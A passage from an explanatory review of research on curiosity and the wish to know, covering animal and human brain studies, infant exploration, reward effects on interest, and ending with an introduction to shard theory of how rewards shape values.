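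The orbitofrontal cortex may represent the features of any option separately, so a separate signal for information there would not show that the wish to know is a separate motive. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that cells there followed the value of whichever feature the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other features. Similarly, a person choosing a flat may think separately about the rent and the view without having a special drive for views.

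*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how the values of information and reward are combined. In the study, 565 people and four monkeys did nearly the same task. Each offer showed four possible payouts, one of which the player would receive at random. Some offers also revealed the payout early. People chose these offers 69% of the time and were willing to give up about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of an average offer's expected payout. One monkey gave up a similar share of its juice, 16%.

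Both species valued information more when the payout was more uncertain. The difference was fairly small in people, who would pay 1.06 cents for information about uncertain payouts and 0.72 cents for information about payouts they already knew. About two thirds of the price therefore did not depend on how uncertain the payout was. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their account.

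The task also tested what kind of uncertainty matters. Imagine that one offer pays 0 or 10 cents with equal probability, and another pays 0 cents a quarter of the time, 10 cents a quarter of the time, and 5 cents otherwise. Learning the outcome of the second offer provides more information, 1.5 bits compared with 1 bit, but the first offer's payouts vary more, with a standard deviation of 5 cents compared with about 3.5. People and monkeys wanted information more for offers like the first. In the heat-pain study, too, people were more curious when the two prizes were further apart. If information is an innate reward, the size of that reward seems to depend on what the information is about.

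On the good-news account, an animal that gives extra weight to good outcomes should like gambling as well as advance news. Most of the people avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both valued information more when the payouts were more uncertain. Among the people, this was true on average both of those who avoided risk and of those who sought it. A single taste for good outcomes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The results don't rule out such a taste in many of the people, because when the experimenters analysed each person separately, uncertainty clearly increased the value of information for only 12% of them.

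In two of the monkeys, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from 375 cells in the lateral habenula, a structure that influences dopamine cells. Many of these cells combined the amount of juice, its timing and the information into a single value, and became less active as that value rose. Cells in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula, usually combined only some of these features. One pallidum cell responded strongly to information but not to juice, and another did the reverse. So the brain may represent information and juice separately at first and combine them later.

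When the experimenters passed a weak current through the habenula, the monkeys chose as if the offer in front of them were worth less. The combined signal therefore seems to influence decisions, not just reflect them. But the current lowered the value of an offer as a whole, so this experiment can't show why the monkeys valued information at all.

### Curious people in brain studies

In one of the first brain-imaging studies of curiosity, *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Min Jeong Kang and colleagues showed people trivia questions and then the answers. Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*. Questions that made people curious increased activity in the caudate and putamen, parts of the striatum, and in the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the brain. The putamen and the frontal region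 were also active when the answer appeared. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues found that people spent more tokens or waited longer for answers they were more curious about.

The magic-trick studies described earlier gave mixed evidence about the reward network. Meliss and colleagues point out that trivia questions mostly produce curiosity by revealing a gap in a person's knowledge, while magic tricks do it by violating expectations. Curiosity produced in these two ways may involve partly different brain activity.

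Brydevall and colleagues used the five-card lottery to separate two things that usually go together, learning more than expected and hearing better news than expected. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp, using these definitions:

reward prediction error = 20 × (new chance of winning − old chance of winning)

information prediction error = information received − information expected

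The 20 is the prize in cents, and information is the fall in uncertainty, measured in bits. The table shows the calculation for the third card when the first two have the same colour and a majority of black cards wins.

| First two cards | Third card | Chance of winning | Reward prediction error | Information prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.875 to 1 | +2.5 cents | +0.41 bits |
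| Black | Red | 0.875 to 0.75 | −2.5 cents | −0.41 bits |
| Red | Red | 0.125 to 0 | −2.5 cents | +0.41 bits |
| Red | Black | 0.125 to 0.25 | +2.5 cents | −0.41 bits |

In the third row, the player learns that she has lost. This is bad news, but it ends her uncertainty. If the brain responded only to good news, this card should have the same effect as the one in the second row, which also lowers her chances of winning by 12.5 percentage points.

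The experimenters measured feedback-related negativity, a change in voltage that appears about a quarter of a second after a person gets feedback. According to one prominent theory, it reflects dopamine signals that reach the anterior (front) part of the cingulate cortex. The voltage was lower after cards that were worse than expected and after cards that were less informative than expected. This is some of the best human evidence that the brain registers information separately from good news.

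But the response might partly reflect surprise at a broken pattern, because the information error in the table is positive whenever the third card matches the first two and negative whenever it breaks the run. Brydevall and colleagues found a similar effect for cards that had nothing to do with the lottery, with a difference of about 1.3 microvolts, compared with 2.1 for the informative cards. The main comparison also involved only 15 people.

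Oosterwijk and colleagues studied curiosity about unpleasant images. While in a scanner, 27 people read short descriptions of photographs, such as one of a soldier kicking a civilian in the head, and chose whether to see each photograph. Another 27 people saw the same sequence of descriptions and photographs without a choice. The first group chose to see 80.6% of the unpleasant photographs and 94.8% of the pleasant ones, but reported following their curiosity more when they chose the unpleasant ones.

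When people read the description of an unpleasant photograph that they then chose to see, their striatum was more active than in people who had no choice. This difference was larger for unpleasant photographs than for pleasant ones, and it didn't appear when the photographs were shown. The striatum's activity therefore doesn't depend only on how pleasant a photograph is. Part of the difference may come from the people without a choice, whose striatum seemed to become less active when they read the unpleasant descriptions.

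Activity in the striatum is weak evidence of pleasure unless other evidence supports the same conclusion, because the striatum also takes part in learning and in choosing actions. A hedonist could therefore not rely on this activity alone to show that people were looking forward to some hidden pleasure, such as a thrill. Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of pleasant situations and 40% of other ones. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is feeling pleasure, seeing the region become active should raise this only to 67%.

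### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues measured motivation and pleasure separately. They judged how much a rat wanted sugar by whether it approached or worked for the sugar, and how much it liked sugar by its facial expressions when they put some in its mouth. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain don't look for food and will starve unless someone feeds them. Yet they lick their lips at sugar, which researchers treat as a sign of liking, as much as other rats do. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine run faster towards a sweet food but show no more signs of liking it. Stimulating opioid receptors in certain small areas of the brain can increase the licking. Dopamine therefore seems to matter much more for wanting than for liking,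 although researchers can't be sure what a rat feels from its facial expressions.

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed how quickly wanting can change. Each time a certain lever appeared, rats got a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and sniffed and nibbled it, although no salt came.

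The learning rule described earlier can't explain this by itself. If a rat's experience had given the lever a value of −1, the value should have stayed there until the rat tasted the salt again and found it better than expected. But the rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again, so wanting must depend on the body's present state as well as on a stored forecast. The rats also couldn't have been remembering a pleasant taste, because the salt had been disgusting every time they tasted it. They would probably have liked it this time, since rats that are short of salt like the taste. The experiment therefore shows that rats can want something they don't remember enjoying, but not that they can want something they wouldn't enjoy.

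Researchers similarly changed their interpretation of experiments on electrical self-stimulation. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. Kesner and colleagues recount that researchers first thought the current produced pleasure, because the rats worked so hard for it. Later observations suggested a different explanation, because the same stimulation makes animals move forward, sniff and work harder for other rewards. They behave as if they were looking for something, whereas an animal that has just had a burst of pleasure might be expected to rest.

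Kesner and colleagues conclude that the current activates a seeking system that also drives curiosity. But searching can be enjoyable too, so the rats' sniffing doesn't show that they felt no pleasure.

These findings remove one argument for the pleasure hypothesis, that curiosity must be a wish for pleasure because it involves dopamine and dopamine produces pleasure. They also make it easier to understand why someone might keep turning over cards without expecting to enjoy the result. However, researchers have separated wanting from liking much more convincingly for food than for knowledge. They can gauge how much a rat likes sugar from its facial expression when it tastes some, but they have no comparable measure of how much a monkey likes finding something out.

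### What happens when experimenters intervene

White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, silenced part of monkeys' brains and measured the effect on their interest in information. They first looked for cells whose activity built up before a monkey learned whether it would get juice. Each trial began with a picture that meant juice was certain, impossible or 50% likely. After some pictures, a coloured signal revealed whether juice was coming. After others, the colour was random, so the monkey found out only when the juice did or didn't arrive.

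The experimenters recorded from three interconnected areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the striatum and pallidum. Of 154 cells there that responded to uncertainty, 65 changed their activity before the informative signal. Many of these cells also did so before the juice when the signal had been uninformative. Their activity was much weaker when the juice was certain, so it didn't simply reflect anticipation of a drink. Similarly, just before an answer came, the monkeys looked more at the picture that meant a 50% chance of juice than at the one that guaranteed it.

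This pattern alone doesn't show that the monkeys wanted to end their uncertainty. In a related task with more probabilities, the cells responded most when the chance of juice was 50%, less when it was 25% or 75%, and least when the outcome was certain. The formula for the value of good news, ½p(1 − p), gives 0.125, 0.094 and 0 for these cases, so hoping for good news could have produced the same activity.

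For the intervention, the experimenters used a task in which a monkey had to look at a picture to get information. Monkeys looked sooner at informative pictures than at uninformative ones. The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences cells, into the striatum in nine sessions and the pallidum in eight. They compared these with 26 sessions in which they injected only salt water or imitated an injection without injecting anything.

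Using a drug to silence cells on one side of the brain made the monkeys favour informative pictures less strongly when the pictures appeared on the opposite side of the screen, but had no significant effect for pictures on the same side. Drowsiness or thirst is therefore an unlikely explanation, because either should have changed the monkeys' behaviour on both sides. In the striatum, the drug made monkeys slower to look at informative pictures, while in the pallidum it made them quicker to look at uninformative ones. The experimenters found no general loss of motivation that could explain either result.

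So this network helps move a monkey's eyes towards the answer, as well as becoming active when the monkey is curious. This is stronger evidence than any of the recordings provide. But the drug changed how quickly the monkeys looked, and the experiment didn't measure how much juice they would give up for information. The monkeys also still favoured information to some extent.

In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (2020), Vellani, de Vries and colleagues gave 116 people L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. Participants invested in an imaginary stock market. In each of 200 rounds, they saw whether the market had gone up or down, and could pay up to 99 pence to learn, or to avoid learning, what their own shares were now worth. They couldn't use the information to change their investments.

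If dopamine produced a general desire for information, one would expect the drug to increase it. But the two groups behaved almost identically overall:

| | Placebo | L-DOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people paid to know | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Rounds in which people paid not to know | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Average payment to know | 18.2p | 15.7p |
| Average payment not to know | 11.3p | 10.0p |

L-DOPA did change what people wanted to know about. People given the placebo would pay more for information the further the market had risen, but not the further it had fallen. Those given L-DOPA would pay more after larger movements in either direction. Vellani and colleagues report that the preference for good news disappeared in the L-DOPA group, but the estimates are less clear-cut, since the effect of good news fell from 0.20 to 0.05 and the smaller figure was still close to statistical significance.

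The drug didn't change people's ratings of their mood or their expectations about their shares. Vellani and colleagues suggest that it may have made people expect news of a loss to feel less bad. Dopamine activity might normally dip at the prospect of bad news, and L-DOPA may interfere with such dips. This remains a guess, because the researchers didn't ask people how they expected to feel. If it is right, expected feelings influence whether people want bad news, as the pleasure hypothesis predicts, but the interest in large losses still needs explaining.

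Dopamine may still play a part in the general wish to know. A pill raises dopamine for an hour or more, while the cells in monkeys V and Z responded for a fraction of a second to particular targets. Raising the background level might make such brief signals harder to detect. The results were also compatible with a small overall effect on what people would pay, from a fall of 7.5 pence to a rise of 2.3 pence.

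All these interventions concern information about juice or money. Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues (2021), in *A Cell Type–Specific Cortico-Subcortical Brain Circuit for Investigatory and Novelty-Seeking Behavior*, studied how mice investigate new objects and unfamiliar mice, which comes closer to ordinary curiosity. A mouse may sniff a new object briefly or go on to bite and handle it. The researchers found that this deeper investigation depends on inhibitory cells in the zona incerta, a thin region beneath the thalamus. These cells receive signals from the front of the brain and inhibit the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain.

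When the experimenters activated the cells, mice investigated more deeply, and when they silenced them, mice investigated less. The objects didn't signal food or water, so the mice can't have been investigating them for good news about a coming reward. The main pathway in this circuit also differs from the one that runs from dopamine cells to the striatum. The drive to investigate may therefore influence action through its own pathway, even if the dopamine system also affects the drive's strength.

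A specialised circuit for investigating new objects probably supports the innate-reward hypothesis, because the behaviour is so widespread. But a specialised circuit alone doesn't show that a behaviour is innate. Literate people have an area of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words because they learned to read. The circuit could also produce investigation directly, as a reflex produces a blink, without making what the mouse finds out rewarding. An experimenter could test this by checking whether a mouse learns a new action that only gives it access to new objects, and whether silencing the cells prevents the learning.

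### Why a shared signal fits several hypotheses

The signal in the habenula shows how much a monkey wants information but not why, because a common value signal for water and information would be compatible with all four hypotheses about the wish to know. If the monkey wants information for the pleasure it expects, its brain has to weigh that pleasure against a drink. If information is a learned means to water, it will acquire value in the same way as the tone that predicts juice. An innate reward for information would also have to compete with thirst. Even a value that no longer depended on reward would have to influence the same decisions, or the monkey could never act on it when thirsty.

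The findings are more useful as evidence against particular versions of the hypotheses. Dopamine activity doesn't prove pleasure, so the hedonist will need independent measures of how finding out feels. The idea that animals seek information only because they overweight good news doesn't easily explain why people who avoid risk still pay more for news about uncertain payouts. It also doesn't easily explain the scalp recordings, unless the response to broken patterns accounts for them.

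It is much harder to tell from this evidence whether the value of information is innate or learned. The trained monkeys had seen thousands of signals followed by juice or water, so they could easily have learned that signals are worth looking at. One way to test this, suggested by Robinson and Berridge's experiment, would be to let a monkey drink until it no longer cared about water and then offer it information about the size of the next drink. If the monkey wanted the information only because of its link with water, it should lose interest in the information too. If it still looked at the informative target, and the dopamine cells still responded, that would be good evidence that the information had a value of its own.

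Testing whether a learned value can outlast its reward would require a longer experiment. Experimenters would suppress the dopamine response to information, leave the response to water intact, and offer the monkey the same choice for several weeks. If its preference faded the way the tone's value faded without juice, the preference would have depended on the reward signal all along. If the preference lasted, and no other reward signal had taken over, it could be an example of what Allport described.

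## How interests are acquired, kept and lost

Adults in lottery and brain-scanning experiments have had decades to learn that information is useful. An eight-month-old has had far less time, so what infants look at and handle is better evidence about how the wish to know begins, although it can't explain why one child comes to love dinosaurs and another chess.

### What infants look at and handle

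In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) showed 50 eight-month-olds a shape that appeared in the middle of a screen, disappeared, and came back in one of four places. It came back in the same place 100%, 80% or 60% of the time, depending on the sequence. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for more than a second.

In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) calculated how much an infant could learn from each appearance of a shape. In their example, the first appearance raises the estimated chance of the shape appearing in one place from 25% to 40% and lowers the chance for each of the others to 20%. By the earlier formula, that is an information gain of about 0.08 bits. Infants can learn less from later appearances, even in the 60% sequences, where the shape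 keeps turning up in unexpected places.

Infants looked longer at a sequence when there was more to learn from it, and tended to look away when there was little left to learn. Surprise and predictability also affected how long they looked, but less. An infant who only liked surprises would have stayed with the least predictable sequences, as an agent rewarded for prediction error stays with a noisy television. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) had similarly found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very unpredictable.

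Slightly older infants investigate with their hands. In an experiment reported in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015), 40 infants aged 11 months watched a toy do something ordinary or apparently impossible. Some saw a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall, and the screen then lifted to show the ball either in front of the wall or on the far side of it. Others saw a toy car slide off the edge of a surface and stay in the air. Each infant then had a minute with that toy and a new one.

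Infants who had seen an ordinary event explored both toys equally, while those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy involved in it. Whether the event was possible accounted for about 14% of the variation in their preferences, after allowing for the type of event. Infants also tended to bang the toy that had passed through a wall, as if checking whether it was solid, and to drop the toy that had floated, as if checking whether it would fall. With ten infants in each group, the result for dropping was just short of statistical significance, but the overall difference between the two kinds of event was clear.

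In the other experiments, which brought the total to 110 infants, Stahl and Feigenson tried to teach them that a toy made a certain sound. Infants learned this when the toy had just done something impossible, but not when it had behaved normally. They also didn't learn it about a new toy introduced straight after an impossible event. They were interested in the particular object that had behaved strangely, which looks more like Berlyne's specific curiosity than general excitement.

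Developmental psychologists still disagree about how to interpret longer looking. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that possible and impossible events have to look different, so infants may be responding to the visual difference. A later experiment by Perez and Feigenson (2022) makes this objection weaker for the results on handling toys. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) reports that infants who found out that the seemingly solid wall was really an archway no longer explored the toy in this way. This is what we would expect if the infants had something like a question and the archway answered it.

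This doesn't prove that the interest is innate, because an 11-month-old has already had thousands of chances to learn that handling things brings food, comfort or a smile from a parent. But floating toys have never brought her more of these than ordinary toys have, so the learned-means hypothesis requires her to have learned something much more general, such as that making sense of surprises tends to bring rewards. The innate-reward hypothesis is simpler here, and it also fits the behaviour of the three-day-old monkey in Harlow's box.

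*Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* reports that some infants are much more interested in impossible events than others, and that these differences are fairly stable. De Boer and colleagues tested 60 children at eight months and again at three and a half years. Those whose looking as infants had depended more on what they could learn tended to have higher IQ scores at three and a half. The researchers measured intelligence, not interests, so the study can't show whether curious babies grow into children with a passion for something.

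By 16 months, infants can ask for information about a particular thing. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed infants two new objects, waited for them to point at one, and then demonstrated what either that object or the other one did. Ten minutes later, infants copied the demonstration better if it involved the object they had pointed to, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely. If finding out is rewarding and infants learn more about what they choose, small early preferences could grow into larger differences in what they know.

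### Goals that people make up

Older children invent things to care about. Chu and Schulz gave 38 four- and five-year-olds two tasks, asking each child to fetch an object in one and to play a game to get an object in the other. In the pencil task, pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and also hung on the wall. In the sticker task, held in another room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet.

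| Task | Harder way | Children who chose it when asked to fetch | Children who chose it when asked to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil | Take one from the wall | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers | Follow the spiral, hop or take another detour | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

The pencil task is better known, but the difference there was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the pencils on the wall were also within easy reach, so a child could take one without jumping. The results are much more convincing when the two tasks are combined, as 25 of 38 children chose a harder way in play and only 7 did when fetching.

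The children weren't behaving at random, either. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept closely to the spiral. One child went round five times, once picking up the stickers and putting them back before another lap, so she can't have wanted only the stickers. Some children may have taken "play a game" as an instruction to make the task harder, and wanted to please the adult. The experimenters kept out of the way to reduce this risk, but a child can follow an instruction when nobody is watching.

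Gershman explains such choices by expected prediction errors. Whether or not he is right, a child who has decided to walk the whole spiral seems to find reaching the end satisfying, although reaching it that way has never brought her anything. Experiments with adults suggest how this could happen.

McDougle and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, asked people to learn from feedback in the form of abstract pictures they had never seen before. Knowing that a certain picture was the goal was enough for them to learn which actions produced it. The goal picture also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and there was some evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep their aims in mind, influenced these signals.

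Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, compared how well people learn from goal pictures and from points. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six images. In some blocks a correct answer earned a point, and in others it brought up a picture labelled "Goal". In the first experiment, 54 people learned less well from goal pictures than from points, and their learning got worse as the number of different goal pictures in a block rose from one to four.

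In the second experiment, with 51 people, the number of goal pictures stayed the same. In some blocks a simple rule, such as "all the goals are purple", separated goals from other pictures, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better with a simple rule. Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold a goal in working memory, the limited store for what they are thinking about at the moment. With practice they reduce the goal to a rule, move the rule to long-term memory and apply it automatically. A chess player might begin by aiming for one position and end up pleased, without thinking about it, whenever she controls the centre of the board.

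Molinaro and Collins call such outcomes a third class of reward, because they get their value from a person's current aims and not from an association with food or money. This classification may be premature, because the participants had spent their lives in families and schools where doing what someone asked brought approval. The label "Goal" could therefore have been a secondary reward before the experiment began, even though the picture was new.

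Researchers can also easily mistake a signal of success for a signal of reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. Earlier experiments had nearly always asked for the best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the task. When people had to pick the worst, their choices and much of their brain activity followed the task instead of the reward, although there were separate signals of expected reward. Some brain activity that researchers have attributed to an option's value may therefore reflect only how well the option fits the person's goal.

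These experiments make it plausible that an arbitrary aim can strengthen behaviour within minutes of someone adopting it. That would explain how a new activity gets started, but most people drop such aims just as quickly. The child who walked the spiral five times, for example, probably didn't develop a lasting interest in spirals.

### How one answer leads to another

The psychologist Kou Murayama proposed a theory of how curiosity can grow into a lasting interest, which he called a reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition. Suppose a ten-year-old learns what a prime number is. On Murayama's account, her interest could develop as follows:

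1. She notices a gap in what she knows. For example, she wonders whether the primes ever run out.
2. She expects the answer to be rewarding, partly because earlier answers were.
3. If she expects enough, she looks for the answer.
4. She finds out that there are infinitely many primes. The answer is rewarding, so she expects more from the next question about primes.
5. What she has learned exposes new gaps. She now wonders whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and the process begins again.

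A general reward for finding things out could produce a love of one subject, such as number theory, without any genes specific to that subject. Which subject it is could depend on chance. A child who happens to get a good answer about fossils will notice more gaps in what she knows about them, while her brother goes through the same process with football statistics.

The process doesn't always keep itself going. Suppose, as an illustration that isn't part of Murayama's theory, that each answer leads on average to 0.8 further questions the child wants to pursue. One question then leads to an average of five in total, counting the first, before the interest dies out. If each answer leads on average to more than one, the interest can last indefinitely. Noughts and crosses raises few questions, and most people lose interest in it once they know how to avoid losing. Number theory raises many,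 but a child may still give it up if she can't see them or if the answers are too hard to find. A good teacher could keep her interested just by pointing out questions she can manage.

Allport left it unclear why one student becomes absorbed in chemistry and another doesn't. On Murayama's account, an unanswered question motivates students only if they notice it and expect the answer to be worth having.

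The theory also predicts that people will underestimate how much they will want to know. Kim and colleagues explain that information is hard to appreciate before one has it, and that people can't easily keep track of how a subject became rewarding to them. They cite an experiment by Kuratomi and colleagues in which people enjoyed a dull task more than they had expected to. The difference was smaller when they were paid for good performance. If people often underestimate their future interest, they may never start on subjects they would have come to love.

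Murayama's theory doesn't require the reward for answers to be innate. Kim and colleagues say the desire for useless information may have evolved, or may develop in each person because information is generally useful. Under the theory, an interest still depends on reward, so the girl's interest should fade if answers about primes stopped being rewarding.

Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger had described the growth of an interest in 2006, dividing it into four phases.

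| Phase | Example | What mainly sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered situational interest | A surprising demonstration catches a pupil's attention | The situation |
| Maintained situational interest | She spends several weeks on a project about it | A worthwhile task and other people's support |
| Emerging individual interest | She returns to the subject by choice and asks her own questions | Her own curiosity, with some help |
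| Well-developed individual interest | She keeps at it for years, even when it frustrates her | What she knows and how much she values it |

Without support, an interest can stop at any phase or fall back to an earlier one. The two accounts are compatible, because Hidi and Renninger describe how an interest changes while Murayama proposes what changes it. But if the phases are real stages, a child's behaviour should change noticeably when she begins to return to a subject without encouragement. Under Murayama's process, her tendency to return could increase gradually, and the borders between phases would then be mostly a convenient way to describe the change.

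To test either account, researchers would have to follow the same children for years and repeatedly measure what they know about a subject, what they want to know and how rewarding they find the answers. Most longitudinal studies have measured something broader. Adele Gottfried and colleagues, for example, followed children from age 9 to 17 and published their results in 2001. The children's enjoyment of learning for its own sake declined on average, especially in mathematics, although they were learning more mathematics every year. Differences between the children became more stable with age.

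The average decline in interest is a problem for any theory in which knowledge automatically increases interest. Murayama can reply that school often answers questions pupils haven't asked, so they gain knowledge without the reward. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test by measuring knowledge alone. The increasing stability fits both accounts, since differences between children should widen if interest reinforces itself, or if only some children reach the later phases.

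### Paying people for what they already like

If the girl does mathematics only because it has led to praise or prizes, an extra prize should make her keener, and her interest should return to its earlier level when the extra prize stops. Suppose drawing is worth 0.5 to a child and a certificate adds another 0.5. By the learning rule, her forecast for drawing rises towards 1 while she gets certificates and falls back towards 0.5 when they stop. It shouldn't fall below 0.5, because drawing is still worth that much to her.

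In 1971 Edward Deci tested whether paying people for an activity changes their interest in it. He had 24 students work on a puzzle made of oddly shaped blocks in three sessions, and in the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students who had earned money spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the puzzle than in the first session, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. A lasting association between the puzzle and money should have made the paid students spend more time on it, but the difference between the groups fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

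In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate, some got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and some got none. When the pens were back in the classroom a week or two later, children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free time on them, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise.

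The surprise group is the most informative because these children did the same drawing and won the same certificate, so neither tiredness with the pens nor the certificate itself can explain the result. The difference was that the others had drawn in order to get the certificate. Lepper and colleagues thought that such children come to see the prize as their reason for drawing. Deci gave more weight to the feeling of being controlled by someone else. On either explanation, how rewarding an activity is depends partly on why a person thinks she is doing it. This fits the experiments on adopted goals, since a child whose goal is a certificate may get less from a finished drawing when there is no certificate to win.

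Murayama and colleagues looked for the same effect in the brain in 2010. They gave 28 people a game in which they had to stop a stopwatch within a twentieth of a second of the five-second mark. Half earned about two dollars for each success in the first session, and nobody earned anything in the second. Left alone between sessions, the paid group played less than the unpaid group. During the first session, the paid group's striatum had responded more strongly to success than the unpaid group's. In the second, it responded almost equally to success and failure, while the unpaid group's still responded differently to the two.

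Success in the game had apparently become less rewarding when it came, not just less attractive beforehand. But this may have been temporary, because the striatum responds to how good a result is compared with what the person has been getting. After a series of two-dollar wins, a win that pays nothing may seem like very little for a while, even if the person has no lasting loss of interest. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to bring people back weeks later, as Lepper and colleagues did with the children.

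Researchers have argued for decades about how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm to interest overall. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, where there was little interest to lose. In their analysis, praise increased the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks, while rewards such as money and prizes reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation. With a reduction of that size, about 37% of people who had received a reward would spend longer on the task than the average person who hadn't.

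Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko published a larger analysis in 2001. They still denied that rewards are harmful in general, and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. But they agreed that a reward can reduce interest in an attractive task when people expect it and get it regardless of how well they do. By then the two sides disagreed less about the results than about how often such conditions occur outside the laboratory. Neither analysis can settle that question, because in most of the experiments people received one small reward and had their interest measured soon afterwards.

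Payment doesn't always interfere with curiosity, either. Meliss and colleagues showed people magic tricks and promised half of them a bonus for correctly guessing how many viewers could work out each trick. A week later, people remembered the tricks better if they had been curious about them, and also if they had been offered the bonus, and neither effect reduced the other. In an earlier study they describe, money improved memory only for trivia questions that people found uninteresting. These results are about memory, so the bonus might still have made people less inclined to watch another trick.

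Overall, the experiments count against the idea that children learn to be interested in drawing or puzzles only as a way to get prizes. They are weaker evidence against the view that this interest depends on approval. Praise increases interest, perhaps because children want approval or because it tells them they are improving. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by having a machine accurately report children's progress to them with no adult present.

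### When the first reward has gone

A man who took up chess to spend time with his father may still play 30 years after his father's death. This is functional autonomy only in the weaker sense, since other rewards, such as the company at his club, may have replaced time with his father as his reason for playing.

An observer could show that a chess player values the game independently of any reward only by finding that he keeps playing long after it has stopped rewarding him. With a learning rate of 0.1, his forecast of reward would fall below 1% of its original value after 44 unrewarded games, or within a year if he played once a week. A person may learn more slowly, and an occasional brilliant game could keep the forecast up, so the observer would need several years of records and a measure of reward that doesn't depend on whether he still plays.

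Nobody appears to have collected such evidence. The stopwatch experiment comes closest, because it measured both the brain's response to success and how much people played when they were free to choose. The two fell together, as one would expect if interest depends on reward. Any players who carried on after their striatum had stopped responding to success would be worth studying, but group averages don't identify them.

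A smaller test could use the method of Molinaro and Collins. People would practise with the same goal pictures for several weeks, until they recognised the pictures automatically. The experimenter would then tell them that the pictures no longer meant anything, and check whether they still learned new actions that produced the pictures. If they did, the pictures would have kept their value after the goal that made them valuable was gone. The experimenter could then keep showing the pictures without any other reward to see whether that value faded.

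## Competing accounts of how reward shapes learned values

Experiments on interests show that people come to care about new things and that reward usually plays some part, but the experiments don't show what reward does to the person. Much of the recent theorising comes from AI safety researchers, who want to predict what a machine trained with rewards will pursue. Humans are the obvious comparison. Most of these researchers published their theories in online essays without new experiments, so the theories have to be judged by how well they fit existing evidence.

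Slides by de Font Reaulx for a 2026 symposium describe a conflict behind these disputes. Theorists want reward to be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, which update what an animal does, but they also want it to be what the agent is trying to achieve. A sweet taste easily meets the first demand, but it's a poor candidate for what a mathematician is trying to achieve when she is so absorbed in her work that she forgets to eat.

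### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. In their view, a value is an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain situations and that earlier rewards have strengthened. They call such an influence a shard.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* describes shard theory's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch in front of him, then to look around for one, and eventually to keep track of where one might be. A reflex-like response to a taste thus becomes a lasting tendency to bring about situations with juice.

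*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) explains how this could happen with very crude reward circuitry. Suppose a baby gets a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward signal, but the reward circuit can't detect which of his brain's activities led to the sugar. It might simply strengthen all activity that began in the last 30 seconds. That would include his response to a bright red disc, his reaching, perhaps the crying that brought an adult with the lollipop, and a pointless kick of the foot. Later experience keeps strengthening the reaching for red discs because it often leads to sugar, but not the kick, which doesn't reliably do so.

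A child therefore ends up with many concerns, each for something that used to accompany reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers the reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts grow into an influence that favours friendship.

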